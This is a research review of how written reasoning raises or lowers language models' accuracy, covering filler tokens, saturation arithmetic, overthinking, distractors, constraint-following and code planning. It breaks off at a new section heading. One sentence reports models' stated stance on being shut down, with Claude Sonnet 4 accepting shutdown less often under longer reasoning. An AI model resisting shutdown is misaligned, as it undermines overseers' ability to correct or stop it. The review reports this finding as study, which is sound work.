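Astra scored higher on competition mathematics when a row of numbers followed each question. A row counting to 10 added 2.1 points, counting to 100 added 9.5, and counting to 500 added 12.4, which brought the score to nearly 90%. Counting to 1,000 did no better. The largest gain was about twice Opus 4.5's gain from filler.

This limits how much of the benefit of reasoning can come from its content. Astra got 77.1% of the problems right without filler, so reasoning could add at most 22.9 points. Filler alone added 12.4 points, or 54% of that maximum. Allowing for measurement uncertainty, the extra tokens probably account for at least 44% of whatever Astra would gain from reasoning on these problems.

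The gains were smaller elsewhere. On GPQA Diamond, filler added at most 3.7 points once scores were adjusted for guessing, and most of the intervals included zero. On tasks that Astra already answered almost perfectly, such as the chains of lookups, filler made no difference.

Filler could be a faster and cheaper alternative to reasoning on some tasks. A model can process the filler in parallel as part of the question, whereas it has to write its reasoning one token at a time. OpenAI also charges a fifth as much for Astra's input tokens as for its output tokens. But finding the right amount of filler requires testing, and these experiments cover only one model on a few benchmarks.

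### The saturation argument

A benchmark is saturated when accuracy is so close to the ceiling that no method can improve it much. According to the saturation argument, reasoning can lower accuracy on such a benchmark even if it rarely turns a right answer into a wrong one.

Let p be a model's accuracy with direct answers. Suppose reasoning repairs a share r of the wrong answers and breaks a share h of the right ones. The wrong answers make up 1 − p of the total and the right ones make up p, so

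change in accuracy = (1 − p)r − ph.

As p rises, there are fewer wrong answers for reasoning to correct and more right answers for it to make wrong. The following table uses made-up rates, with reasoning correcting half of the wrong answers (r = 0.5) and making one in 50 right answers wrong (h = 0.02).

| Direct accuracy | Repaired, in points | Broken, in points | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
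| 60% | 20.0 | 1.2 | +18.8 |
| 80% | 10.0 | 1.6 | +8.4 |
| 90% | 5.0 | 1.8 | +3.2 |
| 95% | 2.5 | 1.9 | +0.6 |
| 97% | 1.5 | 1.94 | −0.44 |

Setting the change to zero gives the accuracy above which reasoning does net harm:

p = r / (r + h).

With the rates in the table, the threshold is 96.2%. It is very sensitive to h, the share of right answers that reasoning breaks. The threshold would rise to 99.0% if h were 0.5% and fall to 86.2% if h were 8%.

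The formula is simple arithmetic and holds for any change to a system, including added tools or agents, though the rates may be very different. The assumption that r and h stay the same as p rises is uncertain. The questions that a strong model still gets wrong are the hardest, so reasoning might repair a smaller share of them. Some of its remaining "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key, which reasoning cannot repair. But a stronger model may also break fewer right answers when it reasons.

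Astra's results suggest that the repair rate remains high. Reasoning removed about 60% of Astra's direct-answer errors on GPQA Diamond and about 80% on ARC-AGI-1, where its direct accuracy was already 92%. Both figures subtract any new errors that reasoning introduced.

Results on the same benchmark, GPQA Diamond, suggest that reasoning helps less as direct answers improve. GPT-5.5 scored 64% with direct answers, while a slightly later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 94.6% with reasoning. This gap of about 30 points overstates what GPT-5.5 would gain from reasoning if Sol is the better model. For Astra, the gap is about 7 points.

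None of these results shows Astra losing accuracy by reasoning. A loss is most likely on a benchmark such as GSM1k, but one as small as the loss in the table would be very hard to detect there. With GSM1k's 1,205 questions and the rates assumed above, the random error in the measured change would be about 0.5 points, larger than the loss of 0.44. An experiment would need about 7,100 questions for the loss to reach twice the random error. Most reports that reasoning does or doesn't slightly hurt accuracy on easy benchmarks use far fewer questions.

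### Easy questions lost over repeated attempts

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight models in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, the Wharton study that found only marginal gains from telling reasoning models to think step by step. Five of the eight had no built-in reasoning. Each model answered all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 25 times per prompt, which makes small losses easier to see.

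Asking those five models to think step by step instead of answering directly raised their average accuracy. The gains ranged from 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini (not statistically significant) to 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Responses took 35–600% longer, an extra 5 to 15 seconds.

The results were much less favorable under a stricter measure, the share of questions that a model got right in all 25 attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10.1 points and GPT-4o did not change significantly, but the other three models got worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 17.2 points, although its average accuracy had risen. Meincke and colleagues conclude that reasoning helped with difficult questions but made the models less consistent on easy ones.

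This fits the saturation argument, because even a hard benchmark contains questions that are easy for a given model. On questions the model always gets right directly, p is 100% and reasoning can only lower accuracy. Reasoning can still correct errors on the other questions, so the benchmark average can rise even as accuracy on the easy questions falls.

However, the strict measure greatly magnifies small losses. If reasoning caused a model to get an easy question wrong 2% of the time, that question would have a 40% chance of losing its perfect score over 25 attempts. A large drop on this measure is serious for a system that has to give the right answer every time. For someone who asks each question once, the average is the better guide, and it favored reasoning in this study.

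Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, to think step by step lowered its average score by 3.3 points and its share of perfectly answered questions by 13.1 points. The same instruction raised the average scores of OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini by about 3 points. All three models already reason without being told to, so these results show only the effect of the extra instruction.

### Worked examples for models that no longer need them

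Added structure can also stop helping when a model has already learned what the structure was meant to teach. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eight worked examples, like those Wei and colleagues used in 2022, still helped newer open models on GSM8K and MATH. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step, even the "zero-shot" prompts, which had no examples. The study therefore compares reasoning with and without examples and does not test direct answers.

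The examples raised scores on GSM8K at first, mostly by showing the models an answer format that the evaluation software could read. The prompt asked for the answer in a box, but the software took the last number in each response. When the researchers changed the software to read the box, zero-shot prompts did best.

They then tried several ways of choosing the eight examples. For most of the stronger models, accuracy was the same or lower than without examples. Examples still considerably improved the accuracy of older and smaller models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. Solutions written by two much stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, worked better as examples than the traditional ones, but rarely better than using no examples.

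The strong models seemed to make little use of the examples. Replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" usually had little effect on accuracy. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these models' training data had included so many worked solutions that a few more added nothing.

Their results are also enough to calculate real repair and break rates for one change of prompt. Without examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B got 183 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K wrong, an accuracy of 86.1%. With eight examples, it solved 92 of those 183 problems but got 91 wrong that it had previously solved. The repair rate was therefore 50% and the break rate 8%, for a net gain of one problem.

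These rates are for adding examples, and the rates for adding reasoning may be quite different. Still, a change in the prompt can alter the outcome on one problem in seven while leaving the score almost the same. Random sampling did not cause this, because the model always chose its most likely next token. But many small changes in wording might have had a similar effect, so an experiment that measures how many correct answers become wrong with reasoning should also measure how many answers change when only the wording does.

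### Direct scores that probably contained reasoning

Some of the most striking evidence for direct answers in mathematics has a simpler explanation. *STEM* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight Qwen3 models with what it calls a zero-shot, non-chain-of-thought strategy and compared the results with published scores for prompts that contained four worked examples with written reasoning.

| | GSM8K, "direct" | GSM8K, reasoning | MATH, "direct" | MATH, reasoning |
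|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 95.5% | 94.4% | 87.0% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.0% | 87.8% | 80.6% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 78.9% | 75.4% | 77.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 32.9% | 59.6% | 17.0% | 32.4% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that writing out steps can lower a model's accuracy in mathematics, because an early mistake carries through to the answer or because the model overthinks an easy problem. They illustrate these explanations with hypothetical mistakes, such as multiplying 2 by 6 and getting 14.

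It is much more likely that the "direct" responses contained written steps. The researchers graded them by asking a model whether a "student's solution" was correct, which suggests that the responses contained more than a final answer. The scores are also implausibly high for direct answers. The 1.7-billion-parameter model got 77% on MATH, whereas the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model in Kurtulush's study, limited to 32 tokens, got no more than 45.5% even on the problems with the shortest solutions.

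On the paper's multiple-choice benchmarks, the prompt asked for a single letter with no explanation, which left much less room for visible reasoning. On one of these, MMLU-Pro, all eight models scored lower than in the published results with reasoning. Direct answers appeared to have an advantage only on the two benchmarks where the models seem to have written out solutions. The reasoning scores for those two also came from other people's tests, so differences in model version, prompt or grading could also have contributed to the gap.

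The direct answers in the Wharton study were probably closer to being truly direct, since the prompt asked for the answer without "any explanation or thinking", though the researchers only requested this and did not force it. When they gave no instruction, most responses included some brief reasoning, so a model's ordinary score is a poor substitute for its direct score.

Astra's direct scores are more trustworthy because the researchers checked for hidden reasoning, but they did not run the same questions with reasoning on. Running GSM1k with reasoning on would show how many of Astra's wrong answers reasoning corrects and how many right answers it changes to wrong ones. Without that comparison, the evidence supports answering such problems directly to save time, but it does not show that Astra is more accurate when it answers directly.

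## Errors that written reasoning introduces

On some tasks, written reasoning lowers a model's accuracy by far more than the fraction-of-a-point difference seen in grade-school arithmetic. An error counts as structure-induced if the same model answers the question correctly without the added steps. Comparing two different models cannot show this, because they may differ in many ways besides their reasoning.

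A single run in each condition can't show that written reasoning caused an error. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time, whether or not it reasons. It will be right when answering directly and wrong when reasoning in 21% of paired runs (0.7 × 0.3), even though reasoning made no difference. The reverse will happen just as often, so there is evidence of harm only if the first outcome is more common than the second.

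The errors that written reasoning introduces have three main suggested causes, apart from the false facts that models sometimes invent while trying to recall other facts. Mistakes can build up along a chain of reasoning, the model can lose a pattern when it tries to describe it, and reasoning can draw attention away from the exact terms of a request.

### Right answers that a model abandons

A model can reach the right answer partway through its reasoning and then switch to a wrong one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens by cutting each reasoning text at every line break and making the model answer from what it has written so far. One cut comes before the first line, which forces a direct answer. The paper calls it harmful overthinking when the model is right at some cut but wrong at the end.

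Most of the tests used models trained to reason about images. On MMStar, a set of questions about images, the model VL-Rethinker answered 62.7% correctly without reasoning and 63.0% with it. Its score would have been 76.7% if its reasoning on each question had stopped at the first cutoff point that gave the right answer. Nobody could achieve that score in practice, because knowing where to stop requires the answer key.

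Luck also inflates the measured rate of harmful overthinking, since each cut in the reasoning gives the model another chance to hit the right answer. But luck probably doesn't explain all of it. Lucky hits should be rarer on free-form questions, which have no options to choose from, yet harmful overthinking affected 24% of those and only 11% of multiple-choice questions. The free-form questions may also have been harder.

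Not all of these losses are structure-induced errors. A model that first reached the right answer halfway through its reasoning might never have found that answer by responding directly. The small difference between 62.7% and 63.0% on MMStar suggests that reasoning corrected about as many answers as it made wrong.

Caldarella and colleagues classified 4,842 texts in which a model had abandoned a right answer. Most of the failures came from faulty logic or misreading the image, and few from miscalculation. Methods that stop reasoning early removed up to half of the unnecessary text but did not prevent these failures.

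### Mistakes that build up along a chain

Suppose a chain has n steps, all of which must be right, and each goes wrong with probability e regardless of the others. The chance that the whole chain is right is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With an error rate of e = 1% per step and n = 50 steps, the chance of getting every step right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Even with so few errors per step, the model would get about two in five of these problems wrong.

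This calculation assumes the model never corrects its mistakes. If it notices and corrects half of them, the effective error rate is 0.5% and about 78% of chains have no uncorrected mistakes. If it corrects 90% of them, that share rises to 95%.

The calculation also doesn't account for how hard each step is. A model that avoids writing 50 steps still has to do the same work, either in fewer, harder steps or in one forward pass. Kurtulush's results on long GSM8K problems show that this can be much worse than writing out the steps.

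Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, combine the risk of adding steps with the benefit of making each one easier. In their simplest version, a model works out a sum with T additions in N steps. Apart from a constant factor, its accuracy is

A(N) = [(1 − T/C) × (1 − T/(N × M))]ᴺ.

M is the model's ability, measured as the largest number of additions it can do in one step, and C is the largest problem its training covers. The first factor is the chance of picking the next part of the problem correctly, and the second is the chance of solving that part. More steps make each part easier to solve but give the model more chances to pick the wrong one.

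This table applies the formula to made-up values, with 18 additions and a 1% chance of picking out the wrong part at each step:

| Number of steps | 1 | 2 | 7 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model (M = 20) | 9.9% | 29.6% | 35.6% | 32.6% | 24.4% |
| Stronger model (M = 60) | 69.3% | 70.8% | 68.6% | 60.5% | 44.8% |

Accuracy rises and then falls as the chain gets longer. The best length is seven steps for the weaker model and two for the stronger one, and it is greater for harder problems. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also predicts that the best length falls as models become more capable.

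The formula's closest case to a direct answer is a single step, which is by far the worst choice for the weaker model. An inverted U therefore shows that a chain can be too long, but it does not show that a model should answer without one.

Wu and colleagues tested their account on small GPT-2 models trained to do long sums. They set how many additions the model did in each step. On sums with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. Because the researchers controlled the number of steps, this is good evidence that longer chains caused the drop in accuracy in these small models.

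The results don't fit the formula exactly. If the steps were independent, these scores would imply an error rate of about 0.8% per step in the 5-step chains and 1.6% in the 24-step chains, whereas the formula predicts that smaller steps are more reliable. Each line of a chain copied out the rest of the sum, and copying mistakes may explain the difference.

In tests of larger models, the researchers generated 60 solutions of varying length to each of 30 questions from the hardest level of MATH. The length with the highest accuracy fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter one. The largest model's accuracy was as much as 40 points higher at its best length than at the longest. Picking the best length after seeing the results exaggerates this gap, especially with so few questions. The formula also has no separate term for checking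 and backtracking, which modern reasoning models do often.

### Length as a cause and as a symptom

Many other studies have found that accuracy peaks when reasoning is of moderate length. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites five of them, and *Critical Thinking* (2025) found a best length across ten tasks that require logic or keeping track of changes. But models probably write more about harder questions, as *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) notes, so a link between long reasoning and wrong answers doesn't prove that the length caused the errors.

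Comparing several answers to the same question removes that problem. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), choosing the answer with the shortest chain instead of a random answer raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 2.2 to 15.7 points, while choosing the answer with the longest chain lowered it by 5.4 to 18.8 points.

The length of a reasoning chain may be a result of errors rather than their cause. A model that makes a mistake early can run into contradictions and produce a longer chain as it tries to resolve them. Cutting that chain short would save tokens without correcting the mistake. In other cases, stopping sooner would help. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes models that have the right answer, check it badly, abandon it, and continue reasoning until they reach a wrong one.

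Experiments that change the length of the reasoning are more informative. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) examined problems on which large models did worse than small ones. Telling the models to be brief raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 points and lowered the small models' by 3.1. Part of the large models' gain may reflect better luck on a second attempt, because the study chose problems they had done badly on. Some reasoning still helped, since asking for only the answer lowered accuracy for both groups.

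*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* used reinforcement learning with several methods of controlling reasoning length. In both mathematics and code, the accuracy of single answers peaked at an intermediate length. But a model's most common answer kept getting more accurate as the reasoning grew, even where single-answer accuracy had levelled off or fallen. Longer reasoning seems to have made the answers more scattered but the most common one more reliable. A developer who takes the most common of several answers could therefore benefit from longer chains than one who uses a single answer.

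Researchers also disagree about why accuracy falls. Wu and colleagues attribute the decline to mistakes that accumulate at a rate that depends on how hard each step is, while *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes it to limits on the model's attention. The experiments with small GPT-2 models isolated the effect of length, but both explanations are still inferences for large models.

Newer reasoning models may not reach their peak in normal use. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that earlier studies relied on older models. It finds that some models benefit from long reasoning on harder tasks, while others do best with short reasoning at any difficulty. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, was still improving at its higher effort setting.

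### Longer reasoning with misleading details

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which they expected longer reasoning to lower accuracy, a pattern called inverse scaling. They tested nine reasoning models in two ways. In the controlled test, they set a reasoning budget, starting at zero for models that could turn reasoning off. In the natural test, they set no budget, collected five answers to each question and sorted them by length. The controlled test is better evidence that reasoning length affects accuracy, although the prompt's wording also changed with the budget, from "don't think" to "ultrathink".

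These are the results for the three models that the paper examines most closely:

| Task | Controlled length | Natural length |
|---|---|---|
| Counting two objects, with irrelevant numbers | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%; o3 and DeepSeek-R1 held steady | Opus 4 fell; R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions; o3 fell slightly |
| Counting two objects, with irrelevant code | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80%; o3 improved; R1 held steady | Opus 4 fell less; R1 held steady; o3 was mixed |
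| Predicting students' grades without examples | Opus 4 got worse; o3 and R1 got worse to varying degrees | Mostly no clear trend |
| Logic puzzles with many clues | Mixed, with some gains | All three fell |

In the counting tasks, the prompt might mention an apple and an orange, followed by up to five irrelevant statements and a question about how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Opus 4 got almost every question right with thinking off, so the mistakes it made with thinking on clearly came from the reasoning. In the first task, R1's accuracy dropped sharply only when the model chose how long to reason. It held steady when the researchers set the reasoning budget, which suggests that R1's long answers were partly a symptom of confusion.

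Gema and colleagues read the reasoning texts and found that models fixed on the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer and then returned to the details. This explanation rests on their interpretation of the texts, but they tested a related explanation directly in another experiment, using trivial questions written to resemble famous paradoxes. One question described the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models often recognized the birthday paradox and tried to apply its solution. Adding distractions tended to raise accuracy, most of all for o3, presumably because the question no longer looked like the paradox.

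In the grades task, models predicted a student's grades from information about the student's habits. Study time was the best predictor of the real grades, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on details such as sleep and stress. Adding 8 or 16 examples of students with known grades to the prompt largely corrected this. Qwen3-32B's predictions, however, improved with longer reasoning.

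The shortest answers to the logic puzzles went through the clues in order, while the longest often tried many possibilities and expressed doubt about earlier deductions. This searching and doubt could have caused the failures or resulted from the model being stuck. Results with a set budget were mixed, so it is hard to attribute the failures to length alone.

The study also asked models how they felt about being shut down, a question with no correct answer. With longer reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's responses that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's rose from 72% to 76%.

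Models stayed accurate as they reasoned for longer on GSM8K and three other arithmetic benchmarks, including one with irrelevant information in its problems, so inverse scaling was not a general result. The researchers had to design new tasks to find the large losses.

Later work suggests that distractions still matter, but not for every model. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that, without distractions, longer reasoning correlated with higher accuracy on two benchmarks and lower accuracy on two others. With misleading material added, it correlated with lower accuracy on all four. The study sorted answers by their natural length, so this result has the same weakness as the natural test.

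*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested how models handle stray instructions inside a reference text, with thinking on and off. Thinking hurt Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters but helped larger ones with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. *BrainBench* (2026) found that, on common-sense questions, extended thinking helped with what a speaker means but hurt on some physics questions and tricks of wording.

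### Patterns that are hard to describe

A prompt can also teach a task entirely by example, showing several inputs with their outputs and then asking for the output of a new input. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, tested 16 models on nine such datasets, including coloured-grid puzzles, number sequences and translations into artificial languages. All the examples followed a rule that a person could state, but the prompts showed only inputs and outputs, with no reasoning.

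Direct answers beat chains of thought by an average of 5.1 percentage points. They beat ReAct-style prompts by 8.0 points and tree-of-thought prompts, which ask a model to explore several lines of reasoning, by 9.6. On two datasets where the researchers could vary the number of examples from 3 to 15, the advantage over chains of thought grew with more examples.

Direct answers had the largest advantage on symbolic tasks, where written steps usually help most. These tasks required the model to infer a rule before applying it, whereas in arithmetic a model has already learned the rules and mainly has to carry them out.

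#### Distance from the examples

Zheng and colleagues suspected that reasoning does harm partly by putting more text between the examples and the answer. They had models recite up to eight of Shakespeare's sonnets, or count down from a number as high as 400, before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this filler text grew longer.

On two datasets, adding filler text lowered accuracy, and adding real reasoning lowered it further. The effect of filler depends on the task and the model, since it improved GPT-6 Astra's direct answers to competition mathematics.

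In another experiment, the researchers took reasoning that a model had already written and moved it in front of the examples, so that the answer came right after the examples. Accuracy rose considerably but stayed below that of direct answers. Together, the two experiments show that the distance between the examples and the answer causes part of the drop in accuracy, and that something else in the reasoning also lowers it.

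The likely cause is a wrong description of the rule. On MiniSCAN, a set of artificial translation tasks, models both identified the rule and applied it correctly in only 5.3% of cases, yet they got 16.7% of the answers right with a chain of thought. They probably reached many of those answers by recognizing a pattern they could not describe. This part of the explanation is less certain because the researchers tested identifying a rule and applying it in separate prompts.

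#### From older reasoning models to current ones

Early reasoning models did no better. On three of the datasets, o1-mini averaged 18.7% and QwQ-32B 13.5%, while four ordinary models answering directly averaged between 22.5% and 28.4%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 26.8%, almost the same as the 26.5% scored by DeepSeek-V3, a related non-reasoning model. The reasoning models used about 40 times as many output tokens.

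More recent results show the opposite for one of the study's nine datasets, the ARC grid puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Astra scored higher on these puzzles with reasoning than without it. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored 40 points higher with reasoning, a gap too large to come from differences between testers. Training has apparently taught models to propose a rule, test it against the examples and try another if it fails, at least for this kind of puzzle.

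### Tasks on which thinking also hurts people

People can also do worse when they try to put a judgment into words. In one classic experiment, people who described a face were worse at recognizing it later. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) took six tasks on which verbal thinking hurts people and adapted them for language models, some of which could also process images.

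| Task | Result for models, from direct answers to chains of thought |
|---|---|
| Recognizing strings of letters that follow a hidden grammar | GPT-4o fell from 87.5% to 64.4% |
| Recognizing a face among similar ones | GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%, and the other five models also scored lower |
| Learning labels when a simple rule has exceptions | GPT-4o needed 12.5 passes through the list instead of 2.9 |
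| Spotting a logical contradiction | GPT-4o rose from 53.2% to 93.9% on one dataset, while some other models fell |
| Judging how full a cup must be for its water to reach the rim at the same tilt as another cup's | No significant difference |
| Choosing the best of four apartments | Mostly gains, including 81% to 95% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the easiest choices |

Chain-of-thought reasoning therefore consistently hurt models in three of the six tasks where deliberation hurts people. Liu and colleagues suggest that the other three depend on human limits or abilities that models don't share. A person may forget most of the details about four apartments, for example, while a model can reread them.

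The paper's most quoted result is a drop of 36.3 points on the grammar task, from 94.0% for GPT-4o answering directly to 57.7% for OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, on a subset of 440 problems. This compares two different models because o1-preview's reasoning could not be turned off. GPT-4o's own loss of 23.1 points when it reasoned step by step, measured on the full set of 4,400 problems, is better evidence that written reasoning introduces errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost nothing on the same problems.

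The researchers came closest to isolating a cause when they tested models on the task with exceptions. Models had to learn labels for ten vehicles over repeated passes, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o's accuracy stalled at about eight vehicles out of ten, which is what relying on the 80% feature would give. When the prompt told models to match licence plates, they did as well with a chain of thought as with direct answers. The harm seems to have come from the strategy the models chose when reasoning, since they could use a better one when told to.

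The idea that written reasoning lowers accuracy on faces because language describes them poorly is mostly an inference from the human experiments. Chains of thought also lowered accuracy when the model only had to say whether two images showed the same person, so confusion about the order of the images can't explain the loss. On the grammar task, guiding the model toward a more suitable method helped, but it still scored well below its direct answers.

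To check whether psychology had helped them find harmful cases, Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with random samples from 378 comparisons collected by Sprague and colleagues. None of 100,000 samples had as large an average loss. But the 50 results included losses of 23 to 39 points for Llama 3.1 70B on the apartment task, where the model often failed to return any answer. Those failures are weak evidence that deliberation harms judgment. The only reasoning model in the study was o1-preview, so the results don't show whether current reasoning models still do badly on hidden grammars or faces.

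### Instructions with exact constraints

Many requests set conditions on the form of an answer, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether chains of thought help models satisfy them. It uses two benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions with several constraints, some of which count only if the model satisfies another first.

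Telling models to reason step by step lowered scores for 13 of 14 models on IFEval and for all 14 on ComplexBench. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0% on IFEval. Researchers read the cases where reasoning had changed the outcome and found that it helped with some structural demands, such as producing valid JSON (a data format) or using the letter q six times. Reasoning hurt when models focused on the content and missed a simple limit, or added a helpful comment that broke a rule.

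Losses were much smaller for models trained to reason. Turning on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking lowered its IFEval score from 90.6% to 90.2% and its ComplexBench score from 69.8% to 69.0%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.9 points below DeepSeek-V3 on IFEval and 0.1 points below on ComplexBench, although the two models also differ in training.

#### Remedies

Li and colleagues tried four remedies. One added corrected examples to the prompt, and another asked the model to review its answer and revise it if necessary. The remaining two used reasoning only on some prompts, chosen either by the model itself or by a separate classifier trained on that model's past results. These are some of the IFEval scores:

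| | No reasoning | Chain of thought | Added examples | Review | Model chooses | Classifier chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 89.3% | 92.1% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 44.5% | 84.3% | 77.3% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 36.8% | 65.1% | 59.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.6% | 57.7% | 63.4% | 74.3% | 59.7% | 68.8% |

The researchers recommend the classifier as the most consistent remedy, but they measure its benefit against always using a chain of thought. For 10 of the 13 models with IFEval results in the main table, answering without reasoning every time scored higher than letting the classifier choose. Some of these gaps are small, and the classifier's scores come from only half the prompts. On ComplexBench, the two approaches did about equally well.

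Having models review their answers was the best remedy for several stronger models on IFEval and sometimes beat direct answers, so an extra step can correct harm from an earlier one. But this review lowered scores for 10 of 14 models on ComplexBench. When models chose whether to reason, they usually recognized when reasoning would help but often used it when it wouldn't.

#### Attention to the constraints

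To look for a cause, Li and colleagues measured models' attention to the words stating the constraints, averaging the attention weights across layers while each model wrote its answer. Attention was usually lower after a chain of thought, and in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model it fell further in cases where reasoning had made the answer worse.

This is only a correlation. A model's attention weights always add up to one, so a longer text leaves less attention for each earlier word even when the added length does no harm. The larger drop in failed cases is stronger evidence, but the researchers did not test whether raising attention to the constraints restored accuracy.

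*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) is a better test of the effect of built-in reasoning because it turns thinking on and off in the same models. On IFEval, thinking lowered the scores of five Qwen3 models by 0.55 to 3.52 points. Of the four Tencent Hunyuan models tested, one had the same score with thinking on, and the other three scored 1.48 to 3.33 points higher.

These averages combine gains and losses. For Qwen3-8B, thinking corrected 5.2% of responses and made 6.5% incorrect. Across the Qwen3 models, it improved performance by 5.3 points on constraints that require planning, such as counting across a whole answer, and lowered it by 8.5 points on those that require exact local form, where one stray comma is a failure. Senthil Kumar grouped the constraints this way after seeing the Qwen3 results, but all four Hunyuan models then showed the same split, so it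 is unlikely to be an artifact of the grouping.

Much of the loss on exact form comes from longer answers, which have more chances for errors. Among pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss shrank to between 1.6 and 2.3 points. This comparison leaves out the cases where thinking changed the length most, so it isn't a clean estimate of the remaining harm.

Models also seem to break some constraints that they considered while reasoning, which casts some doubt on the idea that they simply forget them. For planning constraints, how closely the reasoning text addressed the rule hardly predicted whether the answer followed it. The texts addressed these rules most closely in cases where reasoning had turned a success into a failure. The cause of these failures may therefore lie between the reasoning and the final answer.

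Thinking can still make newer models less accurate on tasks that demand exact form. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% on the character-level tasks in *SyntaxBench* without thinking and 81.9% with it. Training may reduce such losses. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to follow instructions with thinking off. This also substantially improved its instruction-following with thinking on, raising its IFEval score in that mode to 85.3%.

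## Step-by-step reasoning in code generation

Asking a model to think step by step before it writes a program can lower its accuracy, although the clearest case involves one very small model. Good plans and trained reasoning often help on harder problems and do little on easy ones. The effect also depends on the model's size and training, the quality of the plan, and, less predictably, the programming language.

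### Why code is a hard case

A chain of thought may add little to code generation, even though programming is symbolic and usually takes some planning, because a program is already a sequence of explicit steps. A model that writes a 12-line function makes a separate forward pass for each of a hundred or so tokens, and each line can build on the lines above it. A prose plan may only repeat the code in vaguer words, or it may contradict what the code should do.

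A direct answer to a programming problem gives a model more room to reason than a direct answer to a math problem, because the model can work through the problem as it writes the code and can reason in comments. But it can't compare methods before it commits to one. If the second line sets up the wrong data structure, the model can't go back and change it.

Most studies measure success by pass@1, the share of problems for which a single generated program passes every test. The score depends heavily on how thorough the tests are. MBPP, a set of short Python problems for beginners, has three tests per problem, while an extended version, MBPP-ET, has about a hundred. In *Intention Chain-of-Thought Prompting with Dynamic Routing for Code Generation* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-V3 scored 89.0% on MBPP and 63.0% on MBPP-ET, both without a plan.

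Researchers have added reasoning to code generation in several forms. Free-form steps are whatever a model writes when prompted to think step by step. A structured plan follows a set layout, such as a list of subtasks or an outline with marked loops and conditions. Trained reasoning is the long text a reasoning model produces by itself before the code.

Structured plans became popular because free-form steps did little for code. *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that free-form steps raised ChatGPT's pass@1 by only 0.82 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten Python problems. The researchers instead had the model write an outline using sequences, branches and loops, the three structures that make up any program. This beat free-form steps by up to 13.79% in relative terms. Because mistakes in the outline could carry over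 into the code, their prompt warned the model that the outline might contain errors.

### From a faulty plan to faulty code

The following example does not come from any of the studies. The task is to write a function that takes several rows of numbers and returns the largest row total. For the rows [5, 1] and [2, 3], the totals are 6 and 5, so the function should return 6. A model could answer directly with one line, `return max(sum(row) for row in rows)`.

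Suppose it first writes this plan:

1. Start with a total of 0 and a best total of 0.
2. Go through the rows and add each number to the total.
3. Keep the best total seen so far.
4. Return the best total.

The plan sounds reasonable, and the model follows it faithfully:

```python
def largest_total(rows):
    total = 0
    best = 0
    for row in rows:
        for number in row:
            total += number
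        best = max(best, total)
    return best
```

After the first row, `total` and `best` are both 6. The code never resets `total` to 0, so the second row brings it to 11, and the function returns 11. The plan did not make clear that each row needs a fresh total.

An outline with marked loops would force the model to decide where to initialize the total, which might prevent this mistake. It would not prevent the second mistake, starting `best` at 0, because an outline can clearly specify the same wrong value. Even with the loop corrected, the code returns 0 for the rows [−4, −1] and [−2, −7], when the right answer is −5. A test with a single row of positive numbers would catch neither mistake.

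### One instruction in small models

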